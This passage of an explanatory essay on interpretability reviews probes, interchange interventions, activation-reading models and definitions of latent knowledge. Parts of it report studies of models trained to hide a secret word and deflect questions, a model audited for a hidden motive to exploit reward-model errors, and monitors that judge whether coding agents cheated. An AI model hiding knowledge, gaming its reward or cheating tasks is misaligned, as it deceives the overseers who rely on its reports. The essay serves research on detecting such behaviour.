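Linear erasure can also leave a property in a form that later layers can recover. When Elazar and colleagues erased parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, a probe on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. So if erasure does no damage, the network may have rebuilt what it lost. In Network A, which stores only the two bits, linear erasure of their exclusive-or has nothing to remove, even if the output depends completely on it.

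### Swapping a value between two inputs

An *interchange intervention* replaces a variable's value instead of removing it. The experimenter writes down an algorithm that the network might follow, such as "compute the exclusive-or, then output it". The experimenter then runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, copies the variable's value from the source run into the base run, and lets the base run continue. If the network follows the algorithm, its output should match the algorithm's output after the same replacement.

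If the base input is the bits 1 and 0 and the source input is 1 and 1, Network B's activations are (1, 0, 1) for the base and (1, 1, 0) for the source. Copying the source's third number into the base run gives (1, 0, 0), and the algorithm then predicts an output of 0. The version of Network B that copies the stored value outputs 0, while the version that recomputes the answer still outputs 1.

The four possible inputs form 16 pairs of base and source. The version that uses the stored value matches the algorithm on all 16. The other version always gives the base's answer, which is the same as the source's in 8 pairs. The share of pairs on which a version matches the algorithm is its interchange intervention accuracy, which is 100% for the first version and 50% for the second.

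A failed swap doesn't show that the probe did the computation. The version that recomputes the answer had already stored the exclusive-or, and a linear probe reads it out. Evidence that the network uses the information can therefore support the claim that the probe reads it out, but the claim can be true even if the network doesn't use it.

In a real network, a variable rarely sits in a single activation. *Distributed alignment search*, a method by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, therefore learns an invertible map φ from the activations to new coordinates, some of which should hold the variable:

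h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h of the base), with the variable's coordinates taken from φ(h of the source))

Training adjusts φ until the network's outputs after the swaps match the algorithm's. The experimenter then measures accuracy on new pairs. The original method allows only rotations of the activations.

### Steering without decoding

An intervention can also change a network's behaviour when decoders find no trace of the answer. Nadaf gave language models simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. Nadaf steered a model by averaging its activations on prompts with worked examples, subtracting the average on prompts without examples, and adding the difference to the activations for a new prompt. Nadaf then looked for the answer in the unsteered model with the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to an earlier layer.

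On Llama 3.1 8B, steering produced the right capital up to 88% of the time, but the lens ranked the right token in its top ten for at most 5.6% of countries at any layer. Across 12 tasks and six models, steering worked and the lens failed in 10 of 72 cases, while the lens worked and steering failed in three. An MLP probe recovered the answer in five of the 10, so in those five the lens had been too weak to find it.

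In the other five, no decoder found the answer. Three of those come from the colour task, where the probes did no better than their controls, so the test could not have detected a stored colour. The scoring also favours steering, because a steered answer counts if it appears anywhere in up to five generated tokens, while the lens is scored only on the next token. Even after successful steering, the lens found the right capital at most 7.8% of the time. Since the lens at the last layer is the model's own next-token prediction, the difference in scoring probably explains much of the gap.

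Steering a layer can produce the right capital even if the capital wasn't stored there. Steering worked best in early layers, and when Nadaf translated the steering vectors into words, even the effective ones gave mostly unrelated tokens. Nadaf concludes that the vectors specify the task and that later layers then compute the answer.

### Any network can match any algorithm

The map φ in a swap experiment is a trained model, so the old question returns: does the map find the variable or compute it? Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a sufficiently complex map can make any network match any algorithm for its task. The theorem has five assumptions:

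- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activations that lead to it.
- The network has a neuron for each variable of the algorithm, in a suitable order, and at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

By the second assumption, the activations determine every variable of the algorithm, so the map can put one of these variables into its own coordinate and everything else into the spare coordinates. After a swap, the inverse map only has to return activations that produce the output the algorithm predicts. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist.

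This can work even in Network A, where the layer holds only a copy of the input. Let φ exchange the points (1, 0) and (1, 1) and leave (0, 0) and (0, 1) alone, so that its second coordinate is the exclusive-or. As before, the base is (1, 0) and the source is (1, 1). φ turns the base into (1, 1) and the source into (1, 0). Copying the source's second coordinate into the base gives (1, 0), which φ⁻¹ turns back into the bits (1, 1). If Network A's later layers compute the exclusive-or, they output 0, as the algorithm predicts. The same map works for all 16 pairs of base and source.

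| Test for the exclusive-or | Network B, output copies the stored value | Network B, output recomputes it | Network A, later layers compute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, highest accuracy | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Network's accuracy after linear erasure | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap accuracy, third number only | 100% | 50% | no third number |
| Swap accuracy, any invertible map | 100% | 100% | 100% |

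Sutter and colleagues then tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. They used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and gave them sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm first determines whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, then picks the name.

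With an eight-layer non-linear map, the swaps almost always succeeded on the 410-million-parameter model at every stage of training, even though the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. They also succeeded on models of every size with random weights, which can't do the task at all. The experiment therefore goes beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that solves the task. With linear maps, the accuracy rose roughly along with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only after full training.

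One check did reveal a problem with the non-linear maps. The swaps mostly failed when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training. This check resembles testing a probe on new words and has the same limit, because a map that has learned a general rule, like the one for Network A, still passes.

Sutter and colleagues conclude that swap experiments are uninformative without an assumption about how networks encode information. They advise using linear maps if there is reason to believe the network stores the variable linearly. Otherwise, the experimenter has to balance the map's accuracy against its complexity, just as with probes. They lean towards the linear view for the name task, but say they can't justify this formally. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support, noting that nobody had yet found a causal variable that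 a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. However, researchers had mostly searched with linear maps.

### Linear maps can mislead too

A linear map can connect two directions that the network keeps apart, even though it can't compute an exclusive-or from two bits. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with one extra neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is male or female. No later layer uses this neuron. Its activation, g, is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman". The model uses a second activation, n, to choose the verb, writing "is" if n is negative and "are" if it is positive. Both words are singular, and n is −1 for each.

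Suppose the map's coordinates are s = g + n and d = n − g, a 45-degree rotation with a change of scale. "Man" has s = −3 and d = 1, and "woman" has s = 1 and d = −3. Copying s from "woman" into the sentence about a man gives s = 1 and d = 1. The inverse map then gives n = (s + d)/2 = 1, and the model writes "The man are". The map has turned a difference in g into a change in n, so the model wrongly appears to use gender to choose between singular and plural verbs.

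The same thing happened in a real model, Pythia-1B, where a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates made the subject's gender control the verb's number. Sutter and colleagues also prove that an invertible linear map of this kind exists whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output.

A successful swap shows that the later layers respond to the change that the map makes, which no probe score can show. Concluding that they respond to the same variable in normal operation still requires a judgement about which maps to allow. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even perfect agreement between network and algorithm under interventions doesn't show where the network represents each variable.

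Combining a swap with an erasure can make that judgement easier. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and researchers had suggested that it stores whether to carry a one. If so, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations did not reliably produce this change, but the slightly richer linear map did. The direction that separated sums with a carry from those without was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer, as in the example with gender. When the experimenters erased both directions, the model still got 98.8% of the sums right, about as many as after they erased two random directions. The model evidently depends little on the supposed carry variable, unless other parts of the network made up for its loss.

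## If the reader is a language model, whose knowledge comes out?

A small probe starts with no information about the world. To predict a country's capital from the activations for the country's name, it must either find the capital there or learn it from the training labels, and labels for some countries don't help it predict the capitals of others. Since 2024, researchers have increasingly used whole language models as probes. A language model can identify "France" from the activations and supply "Paris" from its own pretraining, even if the network under study never learned any capitals. Testing the probe on countries left out of its training labels doesn't rule this out, because its pretraining covered those capitals too.

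A language model is the extreme case of a powerful probe, because it has billions of parameters to compute with and contains facts that are in neither the activations nor the training labels. It is also the closest thing yet to the reporter in the diamond story, since it answers in words. In these experiments, the reader is the model that describes the activations, and the target is the model they come from.

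### How to turn activations into words

Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced Patchscopes in 2024. The experimenter runs the target on a text and copies the activation of one token. The experimenter then gives the reader, usually an identical copy of the target, a second prompt, such as the start of a sentence about a city. The experimenter replaces the reader's activation at one position with the copied one, and the reader completes the prompt. This takes no training if the two models are the same. Otherwise, the experimenter first fits an affine map from the target's activations to the reader's.

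Latent interpretation tuning trains the reader to answer questions about activations. Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt collected conversations that include an instruction for how the assistant should behave, such as to talk like a pirate. Their dataset, LatentQA, pairs activations from these conversations with questions and answers about the assistant's behaviour. The reader receives the activations of all tokens at one layer, and training adjusts its weights until it gives the correct answers.

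Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, added more varied training. Their reader also answers yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, and predicts up to 20 tokens that come just before or after the ones whose activations it sees. The training set has about a million examples. They add each activation v to the reader's own activation h at a placeholder in the question:

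h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so the added part is as long as h, whichever layer v came from.

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without being asked a question about it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two models together. A verbaliser turns one activation into a few short paragraphs, and a reconstructor tries to recover the activation from those paragraphs alone. Both start as copies of the target model and first learn from summaries written by another language model. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction is close to the original activation. The reconstruction explains 0.3 or 0.4 of the variance after training on the summaries, and between 0.6 and 0.8 after reinforcement learning.

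This training does not require the paragraphs to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also acknowledge that the verbaliser could infer more than the activation encodes, a risk they consider smaller with linear probes.

### Benchmarks that the text alone can pass

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether such readers reveal anything about the target model. They call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not through black-box access such as prompting. A reader conveys nothing privileged if it only repeats information from the input text or its own knowledge of the topic.

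They began with a benchmark from earlier work on these readers. It has six kinds of question, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. They compared two readers of activations with the same language model given only the text and the question. An answer counted as correct if it appeared in the first 20 tokens. These are the average accuracies in per cent:

| Model, as both target and reader | Text only | Latent interpretation tuning | Patchscopes |
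|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 64 | 38 |
| Ministral 8B | 68 | 61 | 27 |

So a reader can do as well on this benchmark without any activations. The comparison applies the idea of conditional probing to language models, although it compares the activations with the text instead of combining the two. The tuned Llama reader scored seven and eight points higher than the text alone on the two questions about athletes, but 13 points lower on the country a food comes from. The Patchscopes scores are also unstable. When Li and colleagues ran the same evaluation with the computing jobs in a different order, the Llama average rose from 38% to 49%.

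They next showed that the activations contain enough of the text for a reader to answer questions about it. They trained a model on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct a text from its activations, then gave an ordinary Llama the reconstructed text and the question. With the activations of all tokens at layer 15, the reconstruction was nearly perfect, and the answers were right 64% of the time, compared with 61% for the tuned reader at the same layer. From a single activation, the reconstruction kept the structure of a sentence but often changed the names, so that a team's move to Pizza Hut Park became a move to the Emirates Stadium. Even so, this method matched Patchscopes on about half of the tasks.

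This shows that a reader could use text inversion, which means first recovering the text and then answering from it, but it doesn't show that the reader does so. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* gives a reason to expect text inversion from activation oracles: most of their training consists of predicting tokens near the activation.

Li and colleagues also trained Ministral to read Llama's activations. On the same six kinds of question, Ministral's accuracy was between 0% and 20%, while Llama scored between 41% and 84% reading its own activations. When asked where paella comes from, Ministral answered Japan. It gets 68% from the text alone, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the low scores. It evidently failed to recover even the subject of the question from Llama's activations. The result is therefore little evidence about privileged information, and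 Li and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have been inadequate. A reader from another model family would be a useful check if it worked, especially if it knew less than the target. *Faithful Activation Verbalization (2026)* trains readers for Llama 3.1 8B that have as few as 0.6 billion parameters.

### People who don't exist

To separate the target's knowledge from the reader's, Li and colleagues invented 72 people and gave each a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. They fine-tuned a target on 500 biographies and interviews per person. The reader never saw these texts. It received the target's activations for a sentence that contained only the person's name and had to complete statements about the six attributes.

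There are three versions of this dataset, PersonaQA. In the original, the attributes fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the shuffled version, he comes from France and likes skiing. In the fantasy version, everything is made up, and Gravos Brixuna of Veloria plays zephyrball. The table gives accuracies for Llama in per cent, averaged over the six attributes:

| Method | Original | Shuffled | Fantasy |
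|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 15.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Patchscopes | 22.7 | 11.8 | 0 |
| Latent interpretation tuning | 32.7 | 3.5 | 0 |

The tuned reader did well only when a stereotype about the name gave the right answer. With activations from the shuffled target, its answers matched the original attributes better than those the target had learned. Patchscopes kept some accuracy on the shuffled version, but it gets one attempt per reader layer, and there are few common sports and board games to guess from.

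Li and colleagues then gave the reader knowledge of its own, using a larger fantasy world with 200 people and at most ten possible values per attribute. When the reader was trained on this world but not on the people in the test, the tuned reader scored 24% on average, about the same as a logistic probe (25%). In the reverse case, where the reader was trained on the people and the target knew nothing about them, the tuned reader scored 27%. None of that 27% can come from the target's knowledge of these people. Some of each score may come from guessing, since picking one of ten equally common values is right 10% of the time.

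They conclude that the older benchmark can show only whether the activations have lost information about the input, not what the target adds to it. They recommend questions about facts that only the target has learned, or questions that the target and the reader would answer differently.

The zeros on the fantasy version are weaker evidence than they look. Li and colleagues checked that the target could recall most of the facts when prompted for them, but it may not retrieve someone's favourite food while processing only that person's name. If it doesn't, that fact isn't in the activations for any reader to find. The facts also aren't strictly privileged, since the target gives them when asked. PersonaQA tests whether the reader's answers depend on what the target knows.

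Karvonen and colleagues replied to an earlier version of the paper with their own shuffled dataset of 100 people. On the open-weight models, an untrained reader got about 5% right and an activation oracle about 14%. On Claude Haiku 3.5, oracles reached 35%. The oracles were trained only on the original models' activations, so they could not have learned the facts themselves. Karvonen and colleagues also point out that the targets' knowledge was brittle, since the targets answered over 80% of open questions about these people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

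### Models that hide a word

In another kind of test, the target has learned a secret that is nowhere in the text. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game like Taboo. Each copy gives hints about its own secret word but never outputs it. The word doesn't appear in the training conversations either, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learns to give.

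The hints can still reveal the word. When Cywiński and colleagues showed them to another language model, it guessed the word 54.5% of the time, while the logit lens found it only 16.5% of the time. A reader that recovers the hints from the activations could guess the word the same way, so a fair test has to use text without hints.

Karvonen and colleagues used prompts that ask for the secret directly, which the targets deflect. Their activation oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, report 46.6% when the oracle sees a single token's activation. They also asked ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight responses agreed. This left 19.4% of the cases, and 94.3% of those answers were right, so the filter discarded more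 than half of the correct answers. Agreement also isn't evidence that the answer came from the target, because a reader that relies on a stereotype will repeat it every time.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence. The researchers took four language models that already had trained autoencoders and fine-tuned three copies of each, one to hide the word "moon", one "ship" and one "snow". They gave the three copies the same prompts and read all of them with the same unchanged verbaliser. Where the text was identical, the verbaliser named the copy's own word at 12% to 25% of positions, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. Neither the text nor the verbaliser's own knowledge can explain that difference, because both were the same for all three copies.

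A high hit rate can mislead unless it is compared with how often the readouts mention the same word when the secret is a different one. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders (2026)* puts into words the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's. For one model, the readouts mentioned "book" in 40% of the cases where the secret was some other word, so the high score on the copy that was hiding "book" was weak evidence that the readouts had detected the secret.

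The source of the answer is less clear in an audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive to exploit known errors in the reward model, the system that scores its answers in training. It had learned about these errors from documents describing a fictitious Oxford study. The autoencoder's training data contained nothing about the study, yet the study appeared in some of its readouts, and auditing agents that used the readouts could identify the motive. But the verbaliser started as a copy of the target, so it had learned about the study too. Applying it to activations from the ordinary Haiku 3.5, which was not trained on those documents, would show how often it mentions the study unprompted. An auditor who only wants to know what the target has learned may not care which copy supplies the answer, but the difference matters for a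 claim that the target was thinking about the study when the activations were recorded.

### When the text does contain the answer

A readout can also be useful when the answer is in the text but hard to state. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B for the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of an essay's writer. They tried 32 wordings of each question. For almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate when it was given autoencoder readouts of its own activations than when it was given the document.

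They take this as evidence of knowledge that Qwen has but can't report. However, the verbaliser is a version of Qwen with extra training in describing texts, which the Qwen that saw only the document didn't have. The verbaliser may have worked out some of the answers itself. A fairer comparison would give the document to a copy of Qwen with equivalent training. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the documents alone, so a capable enough reader could work out answers from the text that Qwen missed.

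In 2026, researchers also tried to get more information from monitors, language models that judge whether a coding agent has cheated on its task. They read the monitor's activations with an autoencoder and trained a simple word-count classifier on the readouts. When the readouts came from the point where the monitor answers, the classifier usually beat the monitor's stated verdict. The same kind of classifier did better still on the monitor's written reasoning, catching more of the cheating that the verdict had missed, though the readouts caught some cases that the reasoning missed. Readouts from evenly spaced positions in the transcript were less useful because, according to Torrielli and colleagues, they mostly described the format of the nearby text.

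### Invented details

Readouts often contain false statements. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) split autoencoder readouts into single claims and had a language model check each against the source text. For the four autoencoders Anthropic had released, 76% to 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. For a text that gives a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one readout gave three wrong names.

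The same readouts were still informative, since a language model that saw only the readout could answer questions about the source text's topic, tense or sentiment with 79% to 86% accuracy. When Lek and colleagues retrained three autoencoders, the readouts became more informative but less accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. Both findings suggest that more training of the same kind won't make the readouts more accurate.

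*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining (2026)* explains how a sentence can be enough to recover an activation and still contain a false claim about it. If a verbaliser mentions a particular Korean king whenever a text concerns Korean history, the reconstructor learns to treat the mention as a sign of Korean history, and the reward is high whether or not the king appears in the text. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the verbaliser's claims are true.

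Readouts also leave out information. *Train the Model, Not the Reader (2026)* compared a verbaliser with a new probe on the same activations from the small model Pythia-160M. When both were set to find the same share of the words that were present, about 80% of the words the probe named were correct, compared with 44% to 63% of the words the verbaliser named. The activations therefore contained information that the verbaliser failed to put into words.

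Bazzani and Mossing reduced the false claims by adding a reward for statements that a language model could verify. They used this reward only in the last 50 training steps, because using it throughout made the readouts vague. But this method can only check claims about the text, and an auditor mostly wants to know what the target is thinking, which can't be checked against the text.

An intervention can test such a claim more directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet, and the readout at the end of the first line suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit in the readout to a mouse, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the second line then ended in a rhyme that fitted the mouse. This is good evidence that the model uses something close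 to what the readout described, but only for the part they edited.

### Controls for a fair test

A correct answer can come from the reader's habits, from the text combined with the reader's knowledge, or from the target's own knowledge. Three comparisons help to tell these apart. The table shows what should happen to the reader's accuracy when the right answer differs from input to input and from target to target:

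| Source of the answer | Text instead of activations | Activations from another input | Same text, another target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reader's habits, such as always saying "book" | stays | stays | stays |
| The text and the reader's knowledge | stays | falls | stays |
| The target's knowledge | falls | falls | falls |

The text-only control should use a reader of the same size, with the same training in answering such questions, as the reader that receives activations. Otherwise, a gap between the two may reflect the difference in training, as it may have for Qwen. The text-only reader should also receive all the text in the target's context, including any hints the target wrote.

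Shuffling the activations among inputs shows whether the answer depends on the particular input. The control is more informative when the swapped inputs are more alike. Lek and colleagues compared readouts for pairs such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". After training, the correct answer was typically 3 to 11 times as probable with the right readout as with the swapped one, so the readouts carried more than the topic. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting (2026)* shuffled activations among prompts of equal length. Thirteen prompts had no partner and kept their own activations, so a stricter version excluded such prompts. The same experiment also inserted random vectors of the usual length, which reduced accuracy to zero, but this is a weaker control because random vectors may just disrupt the reader. Shuffling doesn't help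 when the readout is of a hidden word, because a given target holds the same word on every input.

To test whether a hidden word comes from the target model, the experimenter has to keep the text and the reader fixed and change the target, as Torrielli and colleagues did. The targets should include the original model, before any fine-tuning. If the reader outputs the hidden word as often from the original model's activations as from the fine-tuned model's, the word isn't coming from the fine-tuned model.

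All these comparisons are clearer with facts that only the target has learned. The reader must not be derived from a model that learned those facts, and a linear probe or some other test should first show that they are present in the activations. Without that test, a failure by the reader means little. Even with such facts, the reader may do the last step of reasoning itself. Suppose the target has learned only that Gravos Brixuna lives in Veloria, and the reader has learned that everyone in Veloria plays zephyrball. The reader can then name the sport and pass every comparison in the table, although the target never connected Brixuna with any sport. The question should therefore be about the country, which the target learned, and not about something the reader can infer from it.

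## If the answer is spread across the computation, does the model know it?

The tests so far look for an answer in a particular place, such as one activation, direction or layer. But a network's output can depend on a fact that isn't stored in any one place. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that forecasts a video by simulating low-level physics, and a reporter that must determine how many people are in the room. The forecast depends on the people, since they will appear in the video, but the predictor tracks only particles and doesn't count people. Any reporter would have to identify the people from the particles by combining an enormous number of activations, so it isn't obvious what it would mean for the answer to be "already there".

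They don't think the example is particularly realistic. They worry more about predictors whose concepts are neither finer nor coarser versions of human ones, and that people may have no words for. The atoms are useful because we know exactly what the predictor computes and what it leaves out.

### Gliders on a grid

The same report contains a version precise enough for calculation, set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. The predictor tracks the cells, but the people in this world think in terms of objects such as gliders, groups of five live cells that move diagonally. Gliders don't appear in the rules, and no cell's state shows whether it belongs to one.

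A direct translator has to search for the right pattern of cells. If the predictor assigns probabilities to several possible histories of the grid, the translator adds up the probabilities of those that contain the pattern. For example, if three histories have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first and third contain a glider, the translator outputs 0.7.

A linear probe can't tell whether a grid contains a glider. Suppose two grids each contain a single glider and nothing else, and the gliders are far apart. A third grid has three cells from one glider and two from the other, and a fourth has the remaining five cells. Neither of these contains a glider. Apart from a constant, a linear probe's score is the sum of one weight for each live cell, so its scores for the two grids with gliders add up to the same total as its scores for the two without. It therefore can't give the first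 two positive scores and the other two negative scores, which is also why it can't compute an exclusive-or.

A short program can easily find the gliders. A glider has 16 forms (four phases of movement in each of four directions), and each form fits in a 3-by-3 square. On a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, the program compares 998 × 998 squares with 16 patterns of nine cells, which takes about 143 million cell comparisons. The predictor has made none of these comparisons, but it has computed the grid they depend on.

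### Signs that a model knew better

Christiano and colleagues list signs that together strongly suggest a model knew a better answer than the one it gave, though they don't claim to define knowledge. The question has to be about something definite in the world, with observable effects that people roughly understand, and the two answers have to differ a lot. The model must also understand how people use the words in the question. The most important sign is that some feature of the computation correlates reliably with the fact, and this correlation lowers the model's loss. The same feature must also make the model's output do better in the real world than it would if the worse answer were true.

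This excludes information that the network stores but doesn't use. In the version of Network B that stores the exclusive-or of two bits but recomputes it for the output, the stored copy correlates perfectly with the answer but has no effect on the loss, so only the units that recompute the answer could count as knowledge.

Whether the predictor knows how many gliders there are depends on what counts as a feature. It doesn't know if only single activations and directions count. If any function of the activations counts, then the number of gliders is a feature, and changing it changes the forecast. But whether the third column contains an odd number of live cells is then a feature too, and changing that also means changing cells the forecast depends on. On this reading, the predictor knows every fact about the grid that affects what happens next, however long that fact takes to work out.

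Christiano and colleagues use the list to recognise clear failures of a proposed reporter, not to settle borderline cases like these. They say the signs are not necessary conditions and that they don't know how to test for them, and they leave the final decision to human judgement.

### From what follows to what is cheap to find

Abram Demski, writing on the AI Alignment Forum, tried to be more exact by describing three levels of knowledge. The broadest includes whatever anyone could infer from the predictor's computation. This is close to mutual information, and it requires far too much of the reporter. If the predictor knows how a row of dominoes is set up, the reporter has to report how they will fall. Demski doesn't see this as a safety problem, since a reporter that reports more than the predictor knows still reveals everything the predictor knows. But finding all the consequences could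 take unlimited computation.

The middle level includes only what someone could compute with little effort. Demski's example is a book that explains SuperSort, an imaginary and very fast way of sorting a list. Someone who owns the book knows the method for practical purposes, because they can look it up when they need it, but someone with only an encrypted copy and no key doesn't know it.

At the narrowest level, the system must also know what it knows. Demski imagines a person who believes that water consists of tiny demons, but whose predictions about water all agree with ordinary chemistry. A slightly different version of this person could answer chemistry questions correctly, but the actual person doesn't know that. Demski suggests that deceiving someone requires knowing what you know, since a deceiver must know that it could have told the truth. If so, preventing deception might need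 only the narrowest level, but Demski had no formal definition of it.

For the middle level Demski did offer one, called L-knowledge. It concerns a yes-or-no fact X and a program that receives the complete record of the predictor's computation. The program outputs two bits. One indicates whether it can decide X in this situation, and the other gives its answer. If the program has length K and runs for T steps, the predictor has L-knowledge of X in a situation when the program can decide X there and

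K + log T < L

The program may abstain because otherwise a predictor would know X only if a single program could get X right in every situation, including those in which the predictor doesn't know X. But if we ignored the other situations altogether, knowing X would be too easy, because one very short program always answers yes, another always answers no, and one of them is right in any single situation.

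Abstaining opens a smaller loophole. A program can recognise one particular situation, give a stored answer there and abstain everywhere else. Such a program is about as long as a description of the situation. A random grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells takes about a million bits to describe, while the glider program needs at most 144 bits for its patterns and some more for its loop. On such a grid, a threshold of a few thousand bits would admit the glider program and exclude one with a stored answer. But a grid with a single glider on it takes only a few dozen bits to describe once the program has instructions for drawing gliders, so a program with a stored answer for that grid could be short enough to pass. And a program that recognises people among atoms could be very long, which would force the threshold up. A program that finds the answer from the computation isn't guaranteed to be shorter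 than a description of the situation.

Demski accepts that the definition may include too much, for the same reason as before. That reason applies only to a reporter that someone can build, and nobody can write the cheating program without already knowing the answer. Demski points out that L-knowledge limits how much computation it takes to run the right program, but not how much it takes to find it. L-knowledge also requires the program to be right whenever it doesn't abstain, so a program whose answers are right 95% of the time doesn't count.

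Computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed a related difficulty in a 2011 essay on philosophy and computational complexity. Most people could check that 43 × 37 is 1,591 but might not be able to give the prime factors of 1,591, even though both questions concern the same fact. Aaronson suggests treating knowledge as having a fast method for answering a whole family of questions. Multiplying and factoring are then different abilities, and a stored answer to one question is hardly an ability at all. But one question can belong to many families. It is hard to tell whether a large number is composite in general but easy if the number ends in 0, so someone can know that 432,150 is composite by noticing its last digit. A program that may abstain effectively chooses its own family by choosing which questions to answer, so this definition doesn't settle which family to use when judging what the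 program knows.

### What the logarithm lets through

The logarithm in the definition makes long computations surprisingly cheap. Demski leaves its base open. In base 2, doubling the running time costs one extra bit, as much as making the program one bit longer:

| Computation | Steps | Cost in bits | Time at 10¹⁸ steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million steps | 10⁶ | 20 | under a second |
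| Counting the gliders | 1.4 × 10⁸ | 27 | under a second |
| Looking once at 10²⁸ atoms, slightly more than a person contains | 10²⁸ | 93 | about 300 years |
| Trying every key of 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 128 | about 10 trillion years |

The last row undermines the example of the encrypted book. A program that tries every key until readable text appears needs only instructions for decrypting and for recognising text, and its running time adds little more than 128 bits. Building the key into the program would instead add 128 bits to its length. Any threshold high enough to allow a program that finds people among atoms would almost certainly allow the search too, and the owner of the encrypted book would then know how SuperSort works. Limiting the running time itself would exclude the search but still allow the program with the key built in.

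Demski introduced L-knowledge so that a reporter wouldn't have to work out every consequence of the predictor's computation, then applied it to an AI system's plans. If a security system could have worked out with little computation that a burglar was tampering with the camera, it "could have" taken this into account, and L-knowledge gives that phrase a meaning. Demski conjectures that when a system actively exploits something people don't know, its ability to make plans that rely on a fact implies L-knowledge of that fact for a fairly low L. Nobody has proved this, and the example of the atoms gives a reason to doubt it. A plan could rely on the room being empty only through how the particles move, and a program that finds people from the particles could be long.

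### Christiano's reply

In the comments, Paul Christiano proposed instead that a model knows the value of X only if it behaves differently depending on X in order to get a lower loss. He admits that this isn't well defined either, but thinks the clear cases are enough to work on for now. He also thinks this condition counts fewer things as knowledge than Demski's middle level does, because the model has to use the fact. That may not be true, since the predictor of atoms forecasts a different video when there are more people, so it arguably uses their number even if no program can read that number out with little compute.

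The conditions give different verdicts on three cases:

| Case | Can be inferred | Cheap to compute | Lowers the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or of two stored bits that no later layer uses | yes | yes | no |
| Contents of an encrypted page that the model only copies | yes | only if L is large | no |
| Number of people, for a predictor of atoms | yes | depends on L | yes, if a pattern of atoms counts as a feature |

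Demski had also argued that if the correct translation can be arbitrarily complex, no training method can be sure of finding it. Christiano replied that the reporter may grow without limit as the predictor grows but always stay much smaller, for example at 0.1% of the predictor's complexity. If only facts that lower the loss count as knowledge, there is some hope that the reporter never needs to be more complex than the part of the predictor that uses those facts, plus a fixed amount to account for how people think.

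One objection, in a later post on the same forum, is that this covers only what the predictor represents explicitly. If it represents where the diamond and the vault's walls are, working out whether the diamond is inside the vault takes one more calculation, and other questions can take any number more. The post adds that if someone puts a screen in front of the camera, nothing behind the screen affects the video. By Christiano's condition, the predictor then doesn't know whether the diamond is still there. But the plan can still be rejected, because the predictor has to represent the screen to forecast the picture on it, and a report that something is blocking the camera is reason enough.

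### A waterfall that plays chess

If a reader may do any amount of work, even a waterfall contains the answer. Philosophers including Hilary Putnam and John Searle have used this to argue that computation has no meaning of its own. A waterfall turns each possible starting state into some final state. We can label four starting states 00, 01, 10 and 11, and label the final states they lead to 00, 01, 11 and 10, in the same order. Under these labels, the waterfall keeps the first bit and replaces the second with the exclusive-or of the two. With other labels, the same waterfall could count as playing chess or simulating another waterfall.

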